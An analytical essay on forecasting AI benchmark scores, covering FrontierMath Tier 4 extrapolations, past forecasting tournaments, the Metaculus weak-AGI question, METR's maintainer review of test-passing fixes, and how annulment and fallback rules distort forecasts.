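The curve has a ceiling of 100%, but the strict ceiling on the first edition of Tier 4 was 62%, by Epoch AI's count of faulty problems. The forecast of 74% was therefore higher than any model could score on the old test, though it proved too low for the new one. A forecaster can allow for a ceiling K by replacing s with s/K, the share of the sound problems that the model solves. With K at 62%, the slope rises to 0.367 and the forecast for September becomes 94% of the sound problems.

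| Month | Record score | Simple curve | Curve with a 62% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | 5% | 5% |
| October 2025 | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| December 2025 | 19% | 18% | 22% |
| January 2026 | 31% | 23% | 27% |
| March 2026 | 38% | 34% | 39% |
| May 2026 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| June 2026, corrected edition | 88% | 55% | 83% |
| September 2026, corrected edition | 97.6% | 74% | 94% |

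(For the corrected edition, the last column assumes that the ceiling is 100% and that the repaired problems are about as hard as the others.)

The intermediate scores weren't used to fit either curve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro, which solved six problems in each of two runs, though the two sets differed. Epoch AI measured Gemini 3 Pro at 19%. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) says GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January, and Digital Applied (2026) puts Claude Fable 5 at roughly 88% in June.

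Both curves fit reasonably well until May, so forecasters could not have told from the scores alone that one was about to fail. On May 11, Epoch AI announced that about a third of FrontierMath's problems had fatal errors. A forecaster who read the announcement and set the ceiling at 67% would have predicted a September score of 91% on the sound problems. Most of the 24-point miss therefore seems to come from errors in the test, and much less from a burst of progress over the summer. A curve through two points is still a crude method, and the good fit with a 62% ceiling depends on a number that nobody had before June.

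Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise, at least up to March. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems on the old test, along with their solutions. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

Traders on Manifold's market for the best Tier 4 score of 2026 did worse than the simple curve. In May, they put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4%.

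### The surprises of 2021 and 2022

The best-known failure of benchmark forecasting came from questions that Jacob Steinhardt commissioned from Hypermind in August 2021. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. For June 30, 2022, they expected 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Scores on the other two benchmarks were closer to the forecasts, rising somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark and somewhat more slowly on a test of images altered to fool the model.

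The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google published on June 30, the last day that counted for the forecast. The previous record was around 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

That one-day margin is a good reason not to judge forecasters by a single resolution, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, which should have allowed for a big paper appearing in time. Part of the problem was Hypermind's interface, which capped how widely forecasters could spread their probability. But Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, worked without that cap and still gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, the level Minerva reached in 2022.

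A year later, the Metaculus community's median forecast for MATH in June 2023 proved about seven points too high, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, where GPT-4 set the record. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts the previous summer. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, which is about as well as a forecaster could be expected to do on two questions.

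The Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy funded has many more questions, 111 in all, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto checked where each result fell in the community's final distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the distribution. That held for all the questions together, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

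The second half of that finding may be weaker evidence about AI than it seems. One of the computing measures was a ranking of supercomputers, which people mostly use for numerical simulations, and the count of new papers over six months depends a lot on conference deadlines. Overall, the forecasts also scored only slightly better than a uniform distribution over the allowed range, and well below Metaculus' average on numerical questions. Forecasts on an earlier set of Metaculus AI questions, from 2019 and 2020, showed no bias in either direction.

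Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts with horizons of about two years were worse than those under one year. That's a little surprising, but two years was a short time for a benchmark in 2021, and we can't infer much from the comparison about questions with longer horizons.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 subject experts and superforecasters in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

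| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In all four cases AI did better than most participants expected, though the QuALITY result is hard to interpret because its leaderboard was neglected. Some superforecasters also missed important news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' distribution for MATH in 2024 put only a 5% chance on scores above 55%, though Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecast a lot in the later stage.

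On the 38 tournament questions that had resolved, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual participants failed to beat either a simple extrapolation of the current trend or a rule that nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Benchmark scores move faster. A forecaster who assumed no change on MATH after Minerva would have predicted about 50% for the end of 2024, when the record was 94.8%.

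### Better forecasts in 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 participants. Most of those who reported AI experience had five years or less, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results Epoch AI reports. The last column shows the expected rise divided by the actual rise.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
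|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, and the one for OSWorld was fairly close until Epoch AI revised the result. The last column averages 90%, so as a group these forecasters slightly underestimated progress, but their error was much smaller than the one on MATH in 2022.

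Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench. Many expected developers to hide good scores, and also reasoned from how hard the tasks looked rather than how fast scores were rising. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecasts were too high. Some pointed out that developers work hard to raise this score. Others argued that a benchmark climbs quickly to saturation once it reaches the steep part of its curve, and forecast something near 90%. That argument is sensible and worked on Tier 4, but SWE-bench Verified had a strict ceiling of 83.6%, so the steep part ended sooner than they assumed.

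The ceiling also affected *AI 2027*'s forecast for the same benchmark, which was more than ten points too high. The scenario predicted 85%, or 425 solved problems, but only 418 problems were sound. It also relied on a doubtful starting score. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress across all the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. By contrast, METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario. The ratio falls to 0.66 only when the comparison uses the project's original graph, which contained an error.

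In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher FrontierMath scores than other respondents but were about equally accurate overall. Three AI Futures staff members who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasts that hurt their rankings most overestimated progress, on SWE-bench Verified for one of them and on RE-Bench for the other two.

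### Are forecasters always too slow?

A simple correction, such as adding ten points to every crowd forecast, would not have worked in 2025. It would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified and the one for FrontierMath, which was already nearly perfect.

It's harder to say whether forecasters have learned. They had seen several years of surprises by the end of 2024, and OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so they had good reasons to expect rapid progress. But five benchmarks in one year aren't independent tests of their skill, because the same few models set most of the records. One disappointing generation of models could have made all five forecasts look too high.

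Forecasters underestimated AI progress again in early 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the survey for 2025, predicted that the longest reported 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. She soon found her January forecasts too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports faster progress in agentic coding than its forecasters had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5.

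AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on January 25, and its questions resolve at the end of the year, so there are no final results yet. Manifold copied some of the questions. On *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders' probabilities implied a median of about 172. The best score in December 2025 was 154, and the usual rise of 14 points a year would bring it to 168, so the traders were betting on a faster rise. On *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, their probabilities implied a median just under four months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November.

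Neither measure has a maximum score, so models can't saturate it as they did Tier 4, but the markets that use these measures depend more on the maintainers. If the meaning of Epoch AI's scores changes, the resolver of the first market may adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous. The second market resolves using a new set of METR tasks only if that set is a clear successor with comparable difficulty.

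### Questions that outlive their test

Manifold's two markets on whether an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath, one before 2027 and one before 2028, were useful as a pair while both answers were open. According to Digital Applied, Claude Fable 5 scored about 87% on Tiers 1–3 of the corrected edition and about 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026. If the moderators accept that edition, the answer to both questions is yes, and forecasts on the later market will stay at about 99% for its last year and a half.

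A question whose answer is nearly certain can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. Under the Brier score, forecasters who give 99% and 95% to an event that happens receive penalties of 0.0001 and 0.0025. Both are tiny compared with the penalties they might have received while the answer was uncertain. If a platform averages a forecaster's score over the life of the question, the months when the answer was nearly certain can also hide earlier mistakes.

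Asking for the best score on a distant date has the same problem. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for the best MATH score in 2030 as well as in 2024. The record had reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, which left about five points for improvement, so the 2030 result may depend more on how many answer keys are wrong than on what AI can do.

Long questions can also distort studies of accuracy. A question about whether a score will be reached by some date can resolve Yes at any time before then, but it usually resolves No only at the deadline. Suppose 100 such questions have four years to run, and forecasters correctly give each a 60% chance. After two years, 30 have resolved, all of them Yes. A reviewer who counts only resolved questions would conclude that the forecasts were much too low, even though 60 of the 100 will eventually resolve Yes.

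The olympiad question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has this flaw. It asked what year AI would win gold, so it had resolved by 2025 only because AI won early. Without it, the average probability that superforecasters gave to the actual outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' rises from 24.6% to 30%. Both averages are low even then, so the institute's conclusion still holds.

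The same flaw is more serious in a study of AI models as forecasters. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict when scientific advances would occur, using advances from after the models' training cutoffs. All six models' predictions were too late on average, GPT-5.4's by 9.5 months. But the study included only advances that had occurred by March 2026. A model that gave sensible dates for a mixture of early and late advances would also look too late if tested only on the early ones.

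### Shorter horizons and staggered thresholds

Before choosing a deadline, a question writer can estimate how long a test will stay informative. On a logistic curve with slope b, the best score takes 4.4/b months to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. For Tier 4, where the slope is 0.367, that rise takes 12 months. The answer to a three-year question would have been clear for most of the three years, while a one-year question opened at the right time would have covered the full rise.

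The horizon can also be too short. Near the middle of the simple curve, the record on the old Tier 4 rose by about 7 points a month, and the score from a single run on 48 problems could have a standard error of up to 7 points from luck alone. The answer to a one-month question would have depended largely on luck and on which week a company chose for its launch, as with Minerva. Over three months the expected rise is about 21 points, so progress would affect the answer more than noise.

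Several thresholds with staggered deadlines make it possible to see where a forecast went wrong. Suppose someone had asked in the autumn of 2025 whether the best Tier 4 score would reach 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% by the end of each of the next four quarters. The sixteen answers, on whichever edition was current, would have been:

| End of quarter | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | No | No | No | No |
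| March 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A forecaster who followed the simple curve in the earlier table would have been right on thirteen of the sixteen questions, missing only the 60% and 80% thresholds in June and the 80% threshold in September. These errors point to the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI corrected the test and Anthropic's model set a new record. A single question about reaching 80% by the end of 2028 would have resolved Yes without revealing the errors or their timing.

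The sixteen questions provide fewer than sixteen independent pieces of evidence. Claude Fable 5's score settled both the 60% and the 80% thresholds for June, so anyone who averages scores over the whole grid should treat those two answers as closely related.

Each new round of questions can move to a harder test when the old one is nearly saturated. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" Tier 4, but Adamczewski and Bloom report that the same model scored 3% on the 68 unsolved conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős. That test has no earlier trend to extrapolate, so the first few quarterly forecasts will probably be poor. The thresholds should start low, perhaps at three, five and ten solved conjectures, because a question about solving half of them could stay at No for years and then suddenly resolve Yes.

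## Scores that come before or after the capability

A question with a sensible threshold and deadline can still give a misleading date. Forecasters usually care about a score because it stands for an ability, such as repairing software well enough for other programmers to accept the result. A model may reach the score before it has that ability, or have the ability for years before anybody runs the test. The score can also stay low for reasons unrelated to ability, as in elifland's QuALITY question, where the leading developers ignored the leaderboard.

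The best-known question with these problems is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). About 1,800 people have forecast it, and others often quote their median as a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

### The four conditions

Anthony (2020) opened the question on January 18, 2020. An early version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, has four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person could supposedly meet with ease:

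- The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges chat by text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande. Each item asks what an ambiguous word refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" is the trophy.
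- It must reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, using exams from about 2015 to 2020. It has to read the problems from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

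A single "unified" system has to do all this, and it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what is happening in the game. The question resolves after a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developer. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

### What AI systems have shown

In February 2026 the AI commentator Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had met the condition for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd test and GPT-4 for the SAT, which left only the Atari game. A month later, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported more cautiously that GPT-4.5 had "allegedly" passed the Turing test.

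This count combines results from three models, but the question requires one system to meet every condition. A newer model could probably match the older ones on the easier tests, though someone still has to show that it does.

The Turing test no longer has an official version, because the Loebner contest stopped after 2019 without ever awarding the silver prize. Metaculus' administrators have interpreted the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is harder than fooling members of the public in a short chat. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. To assess GPT-6 Astra on this kind of test, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

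Safety training may also keep a capable model from passing a Turing test. If a judge asks for instructions to make a chemical weapon, a formulaic refusal shows that the judge is talking to a machine. A person would refuse too, but probably in different words. The developer could train a version that imitates people better, but has little commercial reason to.

The claim about GPT-3 and the Winograd test is doubtful if the "robust version" is WinoGrande, since even GPT-4, released in 2023, scored only 87.5% on it. Later models have very likely passed 90%, but developers now seldom report the test because they have moved on to harder ones.

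The main obstacle in the SAT requirement is the rule about training data. SAT exams and worked solutions are easy to find online, and companies don't publish full lists of what they train on. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than the nine exams the rule allows, so even a perfect score wouldn't be enough. A developer could filter the exams out before training, but is unlikely to do that much work for a Metaculus question. Blockchain.News also misreports the required score, giving the 75th percentile as "approximately 75%" accuracy, which is a different standard.

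The remaining condition involves the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the Atari-playing system Agent57 appeared. It says the game condition is keeping the question open. But Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, so it wasn't an obvious candidate to meet that condition.

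GPT-6 Astra is a better candidate, given its results on ARC-AGI-3. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps. The rule refers to the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which may allow testers to pause the game while the model thinks. Still, success on other games can't resolve the question.

### Demanding or merely untested

Metaculus still listed the question as open on October 26, 2026. The table shows how its median forecast has moved, alongside the median for a harder question about the first "general AI system", which must also complete a manual task.

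| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | Time remaining | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | 20 months | – |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 10 months | November 8, 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for the harder question moved eight months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later. If forecasters had been thinking only about ability, both should have moved in the same direction. Probably models kept improving but nobody ran the tests. The two questions may also attract different forecasters. By late October, after the release of Astra, the median for weakly general AI had moved almost a year earlier, so forecasters probably don't think the delay is only due to tests not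 being run.

The October forecast also had a quarter of its probability on dates before September 23, 2026, more than a month before the forecast. Some of this may come from old forecasts that nobody updated. But a past date can also make sense, because the question resolves as of the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges rule much later. Someone who thinks Astra already qualifies should forecast a date in early September.

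On one reading, the question is still open because its four conditions are hard to meet, especially together. If each independently had an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2027, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. A strong model would tend to do well on all of them, which raises the chance. But one unlikely condition can still decide the outcome. With three conditions at 95% and one at 30%, the combined chance is 26%, again assuming independence.

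The other reading is that nobody has tested whether a system meets the conditions. A company gains little from showing that its model can play a game from 1984. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. As AGI Society points out, neither named a definition or a test. Their remarks couldn't resolve the Metaculus question, which requires a statement that one system meets these four conditions.

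Forecasters don't seem to have regarded the game as the main obstacle. In November 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was April 2026, about a year and a half before the median for weakly general AI. The Montezuma question allows less than 30 minutes for learning, instead of 100 hours. But it had only 62 forecasters and, judging by its title, doesn't require the same system to pass the other tests.

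The "untested" reading seems right for the Winograd test and probably for the game. The SAT condition is different because running the test wouldn't show what the model had trained on. It is still uncertain whether today's models could reliably fool well-informed judges, and that uncertainty is the best argument for calling the question demanding.

The question could also resolve too early. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would* describes a developer fine-tuning GPT-5 (training it further) on mathematics problems, Winograd items and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same network would handle every task and could explain what it was doing, so it would count as unified. But the extra training might make it worse at everything else. The model would still have to pass the Turing test, which is harder to fine-tune for.

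### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

Software repair provides better evidence of scores that come before the capability. For its study of SWE-bench Verified, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems without being told who or what had written the fixes. The fixes came from four Claude models and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

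Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below the automated test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

The 68% is uncertain because it is based on so few fixes. A 95% interval runs from roughly 54% to 81%, which puts the average gap at roughly 16 to 30 points. Even a 16-point gap is large for a threshold question.

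The gap between test scores and acceptance can be expressed as a delay. In METR's sample, the oldest model passed the tests on 32% of the problems and the newest, released about 15 months later, on 66%, a gain of roughly 27 points a year. If acceptance rises at the same pace, it reaches any given level about 11 months after the test score does. METR estimates that acceptance rises almost 10 points a year more slowly, which would lengthen the delay to more than 16 months. METR considers the evidence for that difference weak, and the difference shrinks when the comparison includes only models that held the record.

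Some rejected fixes had bugs or broke other code, while others only ignored the project's style. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. A forecast question resolved by the test score would not reflect that difference.

The study doesn't prove that these models couldn't write acceptable code. They had no chance to revise their work, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

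The tasks were also small, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks. That study used one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing, so we can't use it to determine how the gap changes with task size.

### Revenue that outran the forecasts

A benchmark score can also understate how much practical effect AI is having. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. But participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, and the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

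Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the total for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the higher base. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, while many participants had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year.

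Some participants may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 people who gave reasons for their forecast, nine explicitly referred to annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year.

Forecasters have underestimated revenue again since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

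Revenue measures what customers will pay, only one kind of practical effect. The same survey overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem, but only 0.625% did. Todd also notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

The revenue result is consistent with METR's study, because a programmer can save time with a fix that needs more work, and a company may pay for a tool whose output it has to check. But the survey shows that people can predict scores well and still be badly wrong about how much customers will spend.

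### Whether a clear answer is enough

One defense of all these questions is that a threshold question only needs a clear answer, and readers can decide for themselves what that answer means. This defense works reasonably well for SWE-bench, because a forecaster who predicts its scores accurately has shown some skill, even if maintainers would reject half of the fixes. Asking directly about usefulness also brings back the disagreements that scores were meant to avoid, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted.

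The defence is much weaker for the question about weakly general AI, which doesn't have a clear answer either. Outsiders can't count the SAT exams in a company's training data, and the word "reliably" leaves unclear how many judges a system must fool. It is also hard to know whether all 1,800 forecasters were predicting these four conditions or their own idea of AGI.

Other forecasts depend on the answer too. One Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and its median in October 2026 was 28.1. If models could have met the four conditions in 2025, but the first one anybody tests comes out in 2027, the recorded interval would be two years too short, which is most of the 28 months.

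The median forecast for the interval between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for the harder "general AI system". Adding medians from separate questions isn't strictly valid, and only 357 people had forecast the interval, but a reader who took the names at face value would still conclude that superintelligence will arrive before general AI.

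A question writer can reduce these problems by arranging the test in advance. For the four conditions, the writer would specify who will recruit the judges and run the game, and how often. For software, the writer could pair the SWE-bench question with one about the share of test-passing fixes that maintainers accept, using the same model and date. Somebody would have to pay the maintainers, but forecasters could then predict the gap between passing the tests and being accepted, as well as the score.

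## Annulment, fallback rules and what they do to a forecast

A benchmark can fail before a question that relies on it resolves. Its maintainers may retire it, the leaderboard may go offline, or nobody may run the new models on it. The platform can then wait for a late score, use another source, switch to a similar test, let moderators judge, settle at the market's probabilities or annul the question. This choice matters even when the benchmark survives, because the best forecast depends on what the platform would do if it failed.

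### What the platforms' rules allow

Metaculus has two ways to close a question without an answer. "Ambiguous" is for cases where nobody can establish what happened, perhaps because a data source has disappeared. "Annulled", which Metaculus introduced in April 2023, is for cases where the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, perhaps because the source has changed its methods. Neither outcome affects anyone's score. Before using either, administrators try to replace a defunct or inadequate source with a "functional equivalent", unless the question's rules forbid it.

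On Manifold, a market's creator normally resolves it. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* says creators should clarify criteria that have stopped working. If the creator doesn't respond, moderators can wait a couple of months. After that, three moderators must agree on an answer, or they resolve the market "N/A". An N/A resolution cancels the market and returns traders' play money. According to Manifold, it also takes back any profit traders made by selling early, which can leave them with a negative balance.

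Under its January 2025 rulebook, Kalshi can choose a new source if the old one is unavailable or has changed significantly, or postpone the expiry date if data is late. If the outcome still can't be determined, "Kalshi may use the last traded price of the Contract to determine the payout". If there is no such price, or the price seems unfair, a committee decides.

For example, traders disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at a Super Bowl halftime show, because she danced but didn't audibly sing. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that Kalshi settled at 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, while Polymarket paid Yes in full. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* puts trading volume in Kalshi's market at more than $47 million.

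Polymarket's *How are markets clarified* says the company can add "Additional context" to a market's rules when something unforeseen happens, but that this "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". If traders challenge the proposed outcome twice, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on it. 0xkowloon's *Market Resolution* lists four possible answers: yes, no, unknown and too early. "Too early" would suit a benchmark score that is merely late.

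Question writers can also build a grace period into the rules. Manifold's *Will SotA on PaperBench (Code-Dev) surpass 75% in 2025?*, about a test in which AI systems replicate research papers, has a deadline of December 31, 2025 but stays open until January 15 to allow for late reports. Two weeks may be enough for a slow announcement, but it wouldn't have been enough for o3's independent FrontierMath score, which came nearly four months after OpenAI's. Without a credible report of a score above 75%, the PaperBench market resolves No, even if nobody has tested the best models.

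The table gives a question for each remedy.

| Remedy | Question | What the rules or the resolver did |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Manifold, PaperBench score in 2025 | Allowed two weeks for late reports |
| Use another source | Manifold, best Humanity's Last Exam score of 2025 | Allowed a consensus of sources if the leaderboard was out of date |
| Switch to a similar test | Manifold, best FrontierMath Tier 4 score of 2026 | Accepts an updated version of "comparable difficulty" |
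| Let somebody judge | Metaculus, best MATH score | Gave Jacob Steinhardt the ambiguous cases |
| Settle at the market's probabilities | Manifold, RE-Bench score in 2025, cash version | Paid 7% to 28% on each range |
| Annul | AI Digest, OpenAI's persuasion risk level | Gave no answer after OpenAI dropped the category |

### The RE-Bench market that paid every range

Manifold had been running some markets in two versions, one with play money and one with "Sweepcash", which gave traders a chance to win real cash prizes. On February 13, 2025 it settled the cash version of the RE-Bench market because it was shutting down all its cash trading, although the market looks as if moderators had to divide the payout because the test failed. The play-money version continued.

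Manifold told its investors that regulatory changes had favoured competitors such as Kalshi and that fewer people than expected had used the cash markets, neither of which was related to RE-Bench.

| RE-Bench score | Price in January 2025 | Payout in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 6% | 7% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 13% | 14% |
| 1.0–1.2 | 19% | 20% |
| 1.2–1.4 | 28% | 28% |
| 1.4–1.6 | 19% | 15% |
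| 1.6 or more | 14% | 16% |

The January prices come from an earlier copy of the Manifold page. They are so close to the payouts that Manifold almost certainly paid each range its market price at resolution. Someone who had bought 100 shares in the 1.0–1.2 range for about 19 got 20 back, but would have received 100 under the eventual result of 1.13. Researchers who collect resolved markets should leave this one out, because its resolution reflects what traders expected ten months before the deadline.

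### A risk category that disappeared

AI Digest's survey for 2025 also included four questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy under which the company rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. One was whether the rating for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's minds, would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI reports a median forecast of 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and the question resolved as "N/A (Category removed)".

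The other three ratings all rose. Forecasters had given those increases probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%, for an average Brier score of 0.26. Including the annulled persuasion question, at 40%, would have made the average 0.28 if that rating had risen and 0.23 if it hadn't. The annulment therefore had a modest effect on how accurate these forecasters looked.

Under a fallback clause, a panel could have applied OpenAI's old definition of "high" to its new models, but the panel would have needed OpenAI's internal test results or money for its own experiments. The question depended on OpenAI's own rating, and OpenAI also decided whether there would be one. Many questions about self-reported scores share this weakness.

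### How annulment changes the best answer

Suppose a question asks whether the best score on a leaderboard will be at least 80% on December 31. The chance of fast AI progress is 40%. Models become good enough to reach 80% in 90% of fast cases and 20% of slow ones. High scores make a test less useful, so its maintainers retire it before the deadline in 60% of fast cases and 10% of slow ones. When that happens, the platform annuls the question. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such questions.

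| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Models good enough to reach the threshold | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Annulled | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not annulled | 160 | 540 | 700 |
| Not annulled, and models reach the threshold | 144 | 108 | 252 |

(This assumes that among fast cases, and likewise among slow ones, retirement is equally likely whether or not models are good enough.)

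Models are good enough to reach the threshold in 48% of the 1,000 cases, but only 252 of the 700 surviving questions (36%) resolve Yes. Models would have reached the threshold in 228 of the 300 annulled questions (76%). A forecaster who knows these rates should answer 36%, because annulled questions aren't scored. Answering 48% instead raises the average Brier score on surviving questions by (0.48 − 0.36)² = 0.0144.

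Traders face the same problem when a market refunds them. A trader who correctly estimates a 48% chance of reaching the threshold might buy Yes at 44 cents, expecting to gain four cents per contract, but would lose 5.6 cents on average because most of the refunds come when the contract would have paid out.

A reader who wants to know how good AI will be is misled in the other direction, because the market is at 36% when the chance is 48%. A later accuracy study would also find that people who answered 48% were 12 points too optimistic, even though their view of AI progress was exactly right.

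If a is the share of questions annulled, y the share of those that would have resolved Yes, and s the share of surviving questions that do, then

overall chance − s = a(y − s)

In the example, this is 0.3 × (76 − 36) = 12 points. The gap disappears when failures are unrelated to progress, since y and s are then equal. It reverses if people abandon tests on which models have stopped improving. If maintainers retired the test in 10% of fast cases and 60% of slow ones, 62% of the surviving questions would resolve Yes.

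The effect can also reverse when a question resolves Yes as soon as any model reaches the threshold. Retiring the test afterwards can't undo an early Yes, but it can annul questions that were heading for No. Metaculus warns about the extreme case, in which a question can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. For example, a question on whether a model will pass an independent test might be annulled if nobody runs the test. If testers only run it on models they expect to pass, forecasters should answer close to 100%, even if they think very few models could pass.

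### What the other remedies would do

Other rules give a different fair price for a Yes contract in the same example:

| If the maintainers retire the test | Fair price of Yes |
|---|---|
| The question resolves No | 25 cents |
| The platform refunds everyone | 36 cents |
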